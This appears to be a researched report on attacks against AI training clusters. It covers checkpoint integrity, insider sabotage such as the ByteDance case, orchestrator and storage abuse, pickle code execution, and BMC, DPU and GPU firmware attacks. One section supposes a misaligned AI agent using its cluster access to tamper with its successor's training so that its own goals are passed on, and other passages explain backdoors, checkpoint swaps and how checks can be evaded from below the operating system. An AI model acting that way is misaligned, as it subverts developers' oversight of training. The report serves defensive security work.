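# Tampering with AI training clusters: measured boot, attestation and checkpoint integrity

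## What runs on a training cluster, and what counts as tampering with it?

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to adjust the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well on its training data. For the largest models, this takes thousands of machines and weeks or months. Tampering means an unauthorised change to the machines, the software on them or the saved copies of the model. A programmer who suspects a change to an ordinary program can read the code, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so an engineer checking billions of them has no independent way of knowing what any one should be.

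### One run through the cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the servers and their accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations for training. The storage zone holds the training data and the saved models. Administrators and users enter through the access zone, and the management zone runs the software that monitors the machines and assigns their work.

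A real cluster shows how a run moves through these zones. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents one with 63 servers and 504 GPUs, on which the company Upstage trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion weights, in late 2025. The run starts with the orchestrator, the software that assigns jobs to machines and restarts them after failures. Slurm and Kubernetes are the common ones, but Lablup, an infrastructure company, supplied its own. The job waits until 60 servers are free at the same time. Those servers then load the training data and the last checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume, from shared storage, which takes about half an hour.

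Then the training steps begin. Each GPU runs the model on a small batch of text and computes a gradient, which measures how changing each weight would affect the error. The GPUs exchange results over a fast local link within each server and over a dedicated network between servers. The optimizer, the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight, applies the combined gradient, and the next step starts.

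One machine can affect all the others when the cluster combines gradients. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's design in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. It runs 10 to 20 copies of the model, called replicas, each on thousands of GPUs and with its own share of the data. Matching GPUs in the replicas add up their gradients, and every replica applies the same sum, so a wrong gradient from one replica goes into the weights of all of them. The replicas are also in different buildings, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on the links between data centres.

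Machines fail often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and Solar Open's training ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, about once every 56 hours. The usual remedy is to replace the broken server, reload the last checkpoint and resume training. On the Solar Open cluster the orchestrator could do this automatically, typically 11 minutes after the failure. Restarts are too routine to raise suspicion, yet at each one the job loads whatever weights it finds. In Meta's design, a replica that rejoins the run copies its weights over the network from the memory of a healthy replica, so guarding the checkpoint files alone would not protect that transfer.

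### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint has to contain everything the next training step depends on. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) list what the Allen Institute for AI's training software saves: the weights at full precision, the optimizer's two running averages for each weight, step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and a manifest of the data. Each weight takes 12 bytes, four for the weight itself and eight for the averages, so a model with 166.7 billion weights needs 1,863 GiB, or about two terabytes.

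The running averages, known as the optimizer state, make up two thirds of those 12 bytes, and training cannot properly restart without them (*DataStates-LLM*, 2026). A finished model does not need them and usually stores its weights at lower precision. For one model, *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports 923 GB for a checkpoint that can resume training and about 225 GB for the deployed weights.

Meta saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour at 20 seconds a step. The Solar Open run saved one about every two and a quarter hours for most of its length and produced 523 in 55 days.

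### The training step as a function

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a training step as a function. In words:

*(next weights, next state) = f(weights, state, batch)*

The state here is the optimizer state. A run applies f repeatedly, each time to its previous output and a new batch, so a change at one step carries into the input of the next.

The state is easy to overlook. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps for each weight *w* a running average *m* of its gradients *g* and another, *v*, of their squares. In slightly simplified form, one step computes:

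- *m*′ = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*
- *v*′ = β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²
- *w*′ = *w* − η*m*′ / (√*v*′ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Someone who alters *m* or *v* changes the next step without changing the current weights, so a check on the weights alone would miss the change when it happened.

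The function f is everything that turns those inputs into outputs, including the training code, the libraries under it, the settings and the random seeds. The Solar Open run, for example, used a nightly development build of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, on top of NVIDIA's libraries for arithmetic and communication. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that someone else carries out, requires the model's owner to declare, before work begins, the optimizer, the measure of error, the batch size, the stopping rule, the preprocessing and the rule for combining results. Random seeds, the starting values for the program's random choices, can decide, for example, the order of the data.

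Hardware belongs on the list because faulty chips can produce wrong results without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults, including silent data corruption, to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. To find such servers, Meta's engineers built a repeatable version of training for a single machine. They fixed the data for every step, switched off some speed optimisations and stopped the libraries from selecting algorithms automatically. Without such measures, running the same code on the same data may not produce identical bits.

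An attacker could change any item on this list, but the people in charge also make such changes. During the Solar Open run, the developers lengthened the training passages from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to 32,000 and then 100,000, and cut the batch from 13,440 passages to 1,440 and then 480. Whether a change to f is tampering therefore depends on whether someone with the authority to approve it did so, which can't be determined from the machines without a trustworthy record of approvals.

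### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security distinguishes three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality concerns who can read the information, and availability concerns whether the system works when people need it. Integrity, in the legal definition that NIST reproduces in its glossary, means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Copying the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the run unharmed, while cutting the power breaches availability. Tampering breaches integrity. The run continues, but it produces something other than what its owners intended.

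Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that this goal gets the least attention of the three. Companies work to prevent outages because they lose revenue, and a detailed framework already exists for defending against weight theft. They divide attacks on integrity into model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and model subversion, which makes it act for the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a political slant, which repeated questioning will reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the harmful behaviour appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. They think the worst form would be a "secret loyalty", where a model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations and needs no trigger. Developers' routine capability tests tend to reveal sabotage, but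 a backdoored model may pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route to both. They rank direct changes to the weights lower, because zeroed or randomly disturbed weights leave obvious traces, such as a sudden rise in the model's error. That argument doesn't apply to a checkpoint swap, in which an attacker carefully trains another model and puts it in place of the genuine one, and they single out that attack as a concern. Planting bugs in the training infrastructure to slow the work is also sabotage, judged by its aim, but Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks aside while calling them quite plausible.

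### Who might do it

States come first on the IAPS list. They have money, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and the means to recruit staff, and some have already sabotaged weapons programmes and industrial plants. Insiders come next. They range from executives who can override security controls to junior engineers with access to the training code. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with its training jobs. Some insiders work for organisations other than the developer. For example, five organisations, including a cloud operator, a storage supplier and a chip maker, jointly ran the cluster that trained Solar Open.

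Intruders start as outsiders. Some steal an employee's credentials. Others may rent capacity on shared hardware and, as Guo and Tomlinson describe, break out of their virtual machine into the host that runs it.

An AI agent with cluster access could also be the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developers') that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Such a model would have ample opportunity, because AI companies use their models to write code and want them to automate research. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among the insiders because they act with access that the organisation gave them.

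Terrorist organisations and criminals matter less here. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist organisations to be limited to poisoning public data, and criminals to prefer theft or ransom, which pay better. The other attackers are hard to tell apart in practice, because an intruder with an engineer's password, an engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service and an AI agent running under that engineer's account can all issue the same commands. A defence that only checks whether the account has permission will let all of them through.

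### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Most defences against tampering begin with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3. The hash of a two-terabyte checkpoint is also 64 characters long, and changing any bit of the checkpoint changes the hash. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

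A hash does not show who computed it. If it is stored next to the checkpoint, an attacker who can replace the checkpoint can also replace the hash. A digital signature makes this replacement detectable. The signer computes the signature over the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, but an attacker who controls the machine that signs checkpoints can use the key to sign a false one.

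Checking a single hash over a huge file means reading the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids that. Take a checkpoint in four chunks, and write H for the hash function:

- *h*₁ = H(chunk 1), and likewise *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄
- *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)
- root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

A change to chunk 3 changes *h*₃, then *h*₃₄, then the root. A server that holds only chunk 3 and a signed root can check its chunk by using two more hashes, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, to recompute the root and comparing the result with the signed one. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of chunks. A Solar Open checkpoint of 1,295 GB, cut into one-megabyte chunks, would have about 1.3 million chunks, and checking any one would take 21 extra hashes.

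The same construction works for other large collections. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies it to a training dataset. If one label is altered, the root changes, the signature no longer matches, and the training program does not load the data. *Sentry* (2025) applies it to models and produces a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model, which shows where a change occurred. *OVIG* includes each chunk's position in its hash, so swapping two chunks also changes the root.

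All of this shows that data has not changed since someone hashed it, but the data may have been wrong from the start. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) likewise notes that its hashed ledger of training protects the record but does not prove that the computation behind it was correct.

### Weights that have to change

A signed hash is often enough to check a finished model. The developer hashes the weights once, signs the result, and can later compare the weights on any server with that fixed value. During training, however, frequent updates leave "no stable reference hash to check against", as Banerjee and Aarne put it. The weights after step 5,001 have to differ from those after step 5,000, and a hash shows only that they differ, not whether the change is the one training should have made or one that an attacker added.

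One answer is to keep a full record of every training step, which Banerjee and Aarne say might include the weights before and after, the gradients, the optimizer state, the settings, the random seeds and the batch. They expect this to overwhelm storage, and a rough calculation supports them. At 12 bytes a weight, saving the weights and optimizer state of a model with two trillion weights takes 24 terabytes. Saving them at every step, with one step every 20 seconds, would take about 100 petabytes a day.

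Code, libraries and firmware, however, should stay the same between approved changes, so they can have known-good hashes, and measured boot lets a server report which of them it started with. A checkpoint should also stay the same between being saved by one job and loaded by another. Re-execution tests the step itself directly, by running f again from a saved checkpoint and comparing the results. This requires training to repeat exactly, and a mismatch may come from a faulty chip rather than an attacker.

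## What can an insider or an intruder in the job scheduler change?

Every large training run depends on people and programs with permission to edit its code, start its jobs and write to its storage. Anyone who misuses those permissions can alter the run without defeating any hardware protection. The best-documented case involves an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

### The ByteDance case

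In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that an intern had planted malicious code in one of ByteDance's training clusters. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the company confirmed it had dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team in August for interfering with model training. ByteDance said rumours that the incident involved 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars in losses were "seriously exaggerated", and it denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models.

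ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt training. An internal notice attributed this to his dissatisfaction with how the team allocated its resources, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. Reuters named the defendant as Tian Keyu in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*.

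In ByteDance's suit, the first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技 in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are part of that sum or in addition to it.

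Tian said in a podcast that month that another intern had been taking over colleagues' GPUs and stopping their jobs. He said he retaliated about five times in ten days, using a program GPT wrote for him that stalled or stopped that intern's jobs. He denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Former colleagues answered with a long technical account. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, compares the two versions. The colleagues say the tampering lasted from March to the end of July 2024, beginning with LlamaGen, an image generator that used fewer than 100 GPUs, and moving on to Goku, a much larger video project. The table lists the main changes they allege and the effects they describe, drawn from that article and from 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

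| Part of training | Alleged change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Noise in a text model that LlamaGen relied on | Images that never improved, with no error message |
| Batch | Inconsistent division of the data among machines | Runs that nobody could reproduce |
| Gradient | Oversized gradients behind normal-looking readings | Calm monitoring charts while the model broke down |
| Optimizer | Occasional updates in the wrong direction | Slow drift, then collapse |
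| Communication | Processes that sometimes dropped out | Hundreds of GPUs waiting until the job failed |

In 2024, only anonymous posts supported the claims that seeds, optimizers, data loaders and colleagues' weights had been altered. Several former colleagues now vouch for those claims under their own names. But no court has confirmed them, and Tian had not publicly answered the new technical details by mid-October. Both sides agree only that an intern used code to disrupt other people's training jobs. The colleagues' allegations all concern model sabotage, and nobody alleges that he trained a model to act for him.

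The colleagues' account of the search shows why such sabotage is hard to recognise. At first Goku's training broke off every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. One machine in a hundred would misbehave and then pass every test when checked alone, which looked like faulty hardware. The colleagues say Tian sat in the debugging meetings and adjusted his code to whatever the team planned to check next.

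The search ended on 30 July, when a team member found altered PyTorch code in the software environment of one machine. According to 凤凰网科技, the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. The next day colleagues found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal directory. The key evidence came from comparing the installed code with the original and checking who had logged in, and both checks could have been made months earlier. The LlamaGen developer had fixed the first fault by downloading a fresh copy of the text model, without learning what was wrong with the old one. Comparing the hashes of the two copies would have shown that they differed.

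### What each access right allows

Anyone with write access to shared code, or to the container images (packaged libraries and programs) from which machines start their jobs, can change *f*, the function that each training step applies. The Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) lists the points where an insider could slip in a change: the source code, the system that builds it, the libraries it depends on and the repository that stores the finished package. An edit to the source code leaves a commit, a dated entry under someone's account. A change to the build system or the finished package doesn't appear in the source code, so a reviewer can find it only by comparing the package with one built separately from the same source.

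Jobs are also vulnerable because they often request an image by a tag such as "latest", which anyone with write access can point at a different image. Requesting the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, prevents this. It would not have helped against the change the ByteDance colleagues describe, because an edit made directly on a running machine leaves no commit and alters no stored image. They also allege that the scripts restored the altered files' dates and permissions. A search for recently changed files would then have found nothing, leaving only the login records and the files' contents to check.

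An attacker with write access to the checkpoint store can instead change the inputs to *f*: the weights, the optimizer state or both. A checkpoint also records the position in the training data, so the attacker could make the run skip or repeat some of that data without changing any weights. Tampering leaves an entry in the storage system's log, if logging is on, and the altered checkpoint won't match any hash stored elsewhere. Crude changes also show up in the model's error.

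People often keep storage rights after they no longer need them. The Hong Kong report *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (星島頭條, 2026) describes an engineer in Beijing whose department had moved to a new cluster and told its staff that they would lose access to the old one. His old password still worked, and in September 2024 he logged in and used top-level administrator rights to delete another department's directory, apparently to make room for an acquaintance's model. The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed. By then it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material and the company's own models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed. If staff can take 17 hours to notice that a whole department's files are being deleted, they could easily take longer to notice that someone has replaced one checkpoint.

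Someone who controls the orchestrator has access to all of these parts at once. The orchestrator determines which image a job starts from, which settings it receives and which checkpoint it loads, so an attacker can change the learning rate or resume the run from another file without editing any code. They can also stop jobs, which is the one kind of interference that Tian admits and is easy to mistake for a routine failure. The job record shows who submitted each job and with which settings, but Kubernetes keeps a full record of these requests only if its operators have configured it to. Since an orchestrator's administrators can often edit its records, a copy has to go to a system that they don't control.

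The model registry is a catalogue of finished models and their versions. Tampering with it doesn't affect the run that produced a model, but it changes what people deploy and the starting weights of any later run that builds on that model. An attacker may not need permission to edit the registry. In *Becoming the trainer*, Brett Hawkins of IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to test their systems by attacking them, describes an attack on Amazon's SageMaker platform that required only read access to the platform and write access to the storage behind it. The testers replaced the model's files in place, so the registry pointed to the replacements.

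Hawkins provides log searches that flag when one account lists the models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. A data scientist making a legitimate update may do much the same, so a person needs to investigate each alert.

### Checkpoints that run code

With some older checkpoint formats, anyone who can write a checkpoint file can also run code on the machine that loads it. PyTorch has long saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call functions, including ones that start other programs. The loading program follows the instructions as it reads the file, before anyone has examined the weights.

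*Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious files on public model-sharing sites, notes that hidden code can run when someone loads a model, whether to use it or to train it further. On a cluster, that code would run with the job's permissions on every machine that loads the file, and again after each restart. It could change the training code or read the job's passwords, so an attacker who started with only storage access would also gain control of *f*. The ByteDance colleagues allege a similar attack, in which a checkpoint opened a way back into the system and automatically triggered later interference.

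Scanners such as Fickling and ModelScan search pickle files for dangerous instructions, but they catch only those they recognise. Weights-only loading instead accepts a short list of harmless object types, enough to rebuild the weights and optimizer state, and refuses everything else. PyTorch made this the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. The same version fixed a flaw that had allowed a specially made file to run code even with the restriction on.

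Safetensors, a file format developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores no instructions for the loader to execute. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of every block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A training program may still keep its settings or its place in the data in a separate pickle file, which needs the same care as any other pickle file.

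Both measures stop code from running, but neither checks whether the numbers in the checkpoint are the right ones. A swapped checkpoint in safetensors format will load normally unless the program also checks a signed hash.

### Intruders from outside

Outsiders have already broken into many AI job schedulers. Their main target was Ray, an open-source program that spreads Python work across many machines. By default, Ray's job interface accepted work from anyone who could reach it over the network, because its developer, Anyscale, expected operators to keep it on a private network. Many operators left it open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, which had been running since at least September 2023. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on the clusters and collected passwords and access tokens. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second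 campaign, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to help find and infect others.

The documented harm in both campaigns was stolen computing time, credentials and data. Oligo warned that the same access would have let the intruders tamper with models, but it did not document a case. The lack of a documented case is limited reassurance, because an altered checkpoint uses no processing power, while mining uses so much that operators eventually notice it. An operator who has found and removed a mining program may also see no reason to examine the weights.

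The IBM exercises show how an intruder might reach the training code. The testers used valid credentials each time. In one exercise, they started with a phishing attack and reached a data scientist's code notebook, where they found the password for the server that tracks experiments. In another, they found an access token on a shared drive and used it to edit a project file in the code repository. The training platform fetched and ran the new version, which gave them control of the machine. A third route began with an administrator's key left in a public GitHub account.

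Hawkins calls the replacement of model files "model poisoning", but the poisoned files contained code that gave the testers a command line on the server and did not change what any model had learned. The exercises therefore show that an intruder can get this access at real companies, but not how well the intruder could use it to subvert a model.

### Approval, separated duties and write-once storage

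The most direct defence against a single insider, or a single stolen password, is to require a second person's approval before a change takes effect. For a training run, this would cover the code, the container image, the settings and the checkpoint it starts from. If a team makes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing takes ten hours a day, and the people who made the changes have to wait as well. This would slow down researchers who try out small ideas all day the most.

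Approving every restart would be impractical at the largest scale, because the failure rate estimated for 100,000 GPUs means 80 restarts a day, many of them at night. The approval has to cover the job's description instead. The orchestrator could then restart the same image with the same settings from the run's own latest checkpoint, and require a second person's approval only when one of those differs.

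A company could also apply the rule only to its main training runs and exempt experiments. That would avoid most of the delay, but it would have left the ByteDance projects exposed, since ByteDance described the target as a research project. The main runs also reuse code from experiments and depend on their results. The second reviewer also has to be independent of the first. If an AI agent writes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, a fault or hidden goal in that model could affect both copies.

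Code review protects only against changes that pass through it. The alleged edits at ByteDance went directly into the software installed on a machine, so they would have bypassed any review of the shared code. Separating duties addresses this by giving the people who write training code no administrator rights on the machines that run it, and by preventing those who run the machines from approving code or editing the logs. Anyone who controls the hypervisor or the firmware can still bypass these restrictions. Separation also slows repairs, because an engineer chasing a fault often needs to log in and change something. A reasonable compromise is for a colleague to grant access for a few hours, with the session recorded and the machine rebuilt from the approved image afterwards.

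People tend to avoid controls that take effort. Hugging Face lets developers sign the models they upload, but Chaudhuri and colleagues note that few do, probably because managing the keys is a lot of work and signing slows the upload. If researchers can skip a control, it will mainly protect the runs of careful researchers, so the orchestrator should refuse any job that lacks the required approvals.

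Write-once storage protects checkpoints after the job has saved them. Users can't change or delete a file until a set date, and in the strictest mode administrators can't either. The Beijing engineer could not have deleted files stored this way. But some systems, including Amazon's, keep the locked version and still accept a newer one under the same name. A job that loads the file by name will then get the newer version, which may be the attacker's. To prevent this, the job has to request an exact version or check the file against a hash from a trusted record.

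This defence takes little of researchers' time but a lot of disk space. Keeping every checkpoint of the Solar Open run would take about 680 terabytes. Checkpoints of a model with two trillion weights, saved as often as Meta saves its own, would fill about a petabyte a day. A developer on that scale would probably lock each checkpoint for a few days and keep only a small selection for longer. Someone who discovers tampering months later may then find that the last clean copy is weeks older than the change.

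## What can be changed from below the operating system?

Job approvals, code review and write-once storage all rely on software that runs on an operating system. Below that operating system, a training server contains several smaller computers, each with its own firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a device. Someone who controls one of these computers can alter a training run without logging in to the cluster, and the operating system's logs may contain no trace of the change.

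### The layers and what they control

The table lists the layers from the operating system down. The Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) is the standard for the firmware that starts a server's main processors.

| Layer | Normal job | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Runs virtual machines and gives each its share of memory | Read and change the memory of every virtual machine on the server |
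| UEFI firmware | Starts the main processors and loads the operating system | Change the hypervisor or operating system as it loads |
| BMC | Lets operators restart, reinstall and update the server remotely | Start the server from another disk image or replace its firmware |
| DPU | Handles network and storage traffic, and often security rules | Change data in transit and, if nothing blocks it, the server's memory |
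| Accelerator firmware | Starts the GPU and manages its resources | Change the weights on the GPU or the calculations it performs |
| Memory chips | Hold the weights, the code and the tables that say where everything is | Change any of these without a write command |

The order is approximate, because some layers can affect layers beyond the adjacent ones. Attackers can also move downwards. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* describes a channel between a server's operating system and its BMC that needs no separate password. An intruder with full control of the operating system can use this channel to take over the BMC, after which reinstalling the operating system will not remove them.

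A check in a higher layer depends on the data that lower layers supply. Suppose a training job verifies a checkpoint before loading it, by hashing the file and comparing the hash with a signed value. The job reads the file through memory that the hypervisor controls, so a malicious hypervisor can supply the genuine file during the check and an altered one afterwards. The hash matches and the signature is valid, but the job loads different data. An attacker who can write to memory directly doesn't need a second file and can change the data in memory once the check has finished.

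Access logs and malware scanners can reveal tampering from below the operating system only if some part of the check runs on hardware that the attacker doesn't control.

### Hypervisors and start-up firmware

A cloud customer normally has no access to the hypervisor or anything else outside their own virtual machine, so an attacker needs a flaw to get out. NVIDIA described one in a July 2026 security bulletin on BlueField-3, its DPU for data centres. According to Cyber Security News, a virtual machine user with few privileges could send a malicious message that wrote data to memory the user should not reach, and might then run code there. The flaw is in the DPU's software rather than a hypervisor, but it crosses the same boundary between one customer's virtual machine and the equipment all customers share.

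Many AI companies rent whole servers, known as bare metal, because they perform better without a hypervisor. This makes the remaining layers more important, because customers have direct access to the hardware and may leave altered firmware behind for the next customer.

UEFI firmware is a good place for an attacker to leave malicious code. It is stored on a motherboard chip, so it survives a disk wipe, and it runs before any security software. The main protection is firmware signing, which means the server accepts an update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot also checks signatures on the software that the firmware loads. An attacker therefore can't simply install their own version, but a signature only shows who approved the code, which may still have flaws.

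One such flaw concerned direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices such as network cards and GPUs read and write a server's memory without involving the main processor. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits each device to the parts of memory the operating system has assigned it. OffSeq's *How Early-Boot DMA Attacks are bypassing IOMMU on modern UEFI systems* describes firmware for motherboards from ASUS, MSI and other makers that reported this protection as active before it had switched the IOMMU on. Until it did, a malicious device could read or change any part of memory. The operating system would then start with a false report that its memory had been protected throughout. The published attack used a device plugged in for the purpose, but a compromised DPU would already be in the server.

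### The management controller

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) runs even when the server appears to be off. An operator can use it to switch the server on and off, see its screen, start it from a remote disk image and replace its firmware. Security software on the server monitors only the operating system, which runs above the BMC.

The best-known recent BMC flaw is CVE-2024-54085, in the MegaRAC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. It lets a remote attacker bypass the login and has the maximum severity score of 10.0. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to be listed there. The entry doesn't list victims, so it doesn't show whether any of them was an AI cluster.

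In its 2019 Cloudborne research, the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that malicious code in a BMC remained after a cloud provider took back a server and gave it to another customer. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* warns that CVE-2024-54085 creates the same danger for providers that rent out bare-metal GPU servers. A developer could therefore start a training run on machines that a previous customer had compromised.

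Attackers can often rely on common weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out a value derived from the password without requiring a login. An attacker can use that value to test password guesses on their own computers, so the BMC never records a failed attempt. Lava judged about a third of the passwords recoverable from public word lists or predictable factory formats.

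Unique factory passwords helped less than expected. Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU data centres, uses ten random capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all of the about 141 trillion possibilities in roughly an hour. Lava tested two machines at a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers, and both still had passwords in the factory format.

In summer 2026 the security researcher HD Moore presented 123 more BMC vulnerabilities, across eight vendors, at the DEF CON conference. Most had no fix yet. Network World reports that the new flaws raised the share of BMCs an intruder could enter without cracking a password from about 12% to about one in three on companies' internal networks. On the public internet, the share rose from about 8% to 21%. One of the flaws lets an attacker log in as any user on OpenBMC, a shared open-source firmware that NVIDIA uses on BlueField.

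The usual defence is to put the BMCs on a separate management network that neither the internet nor ordinary jobs can reach. That would have hidden them from the scans, and it blocks outsiders even when the BMC's login is broken. It fails if a server uses one network port for both the BMC and normal traffic, because a configuration reset can then move the BMC onto the wrong network. It does little against someone already inside. Moore's internal figures show that BMCs behind a company's outer defences can be weaker than those exposed to the internet, though the figures come from customers of runZero, the company he co-founded, and not specifically from AI clusters.

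Large clusters make this harder to manage. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers and at least as many baseboard management controllers (BMCs). An attacker who wants to corrupt the shared weights may need to compromise only one BMC.

### Changing a model through the DPU

A DPU has its own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA recommends its BlueField DPUs for security functions such as threat detection and data access control because they are separate from the server they protect. An intruder who takes over the server can't switch those functions off. The separation also helps an intruder who takes over the DPU, because security software on the server can't monitor what runs on the DPU.

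Eclypsium's researchers demonstrated such a takeover at the CanSecWest conference in 2026. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, by Lyakhov and Michael, describes how they bypassed secure boot on a BlueField-3 and built the first known bootkit for a DPU. A bootkit is malicious code that loads before the operating system and so can control it. The researchers then used the DPU to attack the server's memory through DMA. Firmware signing should have prevented the secure boot bypass, and an IOMMU is the standard defence against the DMA attack.

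In October 2026, Eclypsium researchers used this kind of attack to change the weights of a language model while it ran on an NVIDIA platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one test, the altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

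The attacker needed access to a network that could reach the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. The report doesn't list these settings, but NVIDIA's reply suggests that they included protections such as the IOMMU. A spokesperson said that strong memory access protections can block the attack, and that the company had found nothing in the scenarios "the industry wasn't previously aware of".

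That reply is fair about the method. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts CNN consulted, also said the attack was fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks, though he saw no reason to doubt the results. Eclypsium added evidence that an old method can change a model's answers on a chosen subject while the model keeps working. Its researchers accept that defences exist but say the effect of those defences depends on how operators configure them.

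The demonstration concerned a deployed model, whose weights stay fixed, so an attacker can prepare a change in advance and write it in once. In training, every step changes the weights, and a large model's weights are spread over many GPUs. An attacker who controls a server's DPU might find it easier to change the training program in the server's memory, or to change a batch of data or a checkpoint as it passes through the DPU. If the server hashes each checkpoint before sending it to storage and checks the hash when the checkpoint returns, it will catch changes made on the way, but not changes made in memory before the hashing.

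An IOMMU narrows these options by limiting which memory the DPU can access, if operators turn it on. Operators of training clusters have a reason to leave it off, because some of the associated checks can slow direct transfers between network cards and GPUs. Even a well-configured IOMMU has to let the DPU write to the memory it uses to deliver data, so it can't stop the DPU from delivering altered data.

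### Inside the accelerator

A modern GPU contains a small processor that runs signed firmware to start the chip and manage its memory. There is less public evidence of attacks on GPUs than on BMCs or DPUs, and the clearest recent example required physical access to the card. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher briefly disturbed an NVIDIA chip's power supply during start-up and changed permanent settings, stored in fuses, that should have been locked. The chip has the same basic design as the A100, a widely used training accelerator.

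The researcher used this to unlock memory and processing power on a cheap card, and did not change any model. It matters for tampering because firmware checks depend on settings and keys that chip makers commonly store in fuses. As with the physical attacks on trusted execution environments, the threat comes mainly from people who can enter the data centre or handle the hardware before delivery.

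Someone who can alter the chip's design has a more powerful option. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack in which researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida split a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that ran it. They changed at most three of the model's neurons to give unusually high values when a trigger appeared in an image. A hidden circuit in the chip detected those values and forced the wrong answer.

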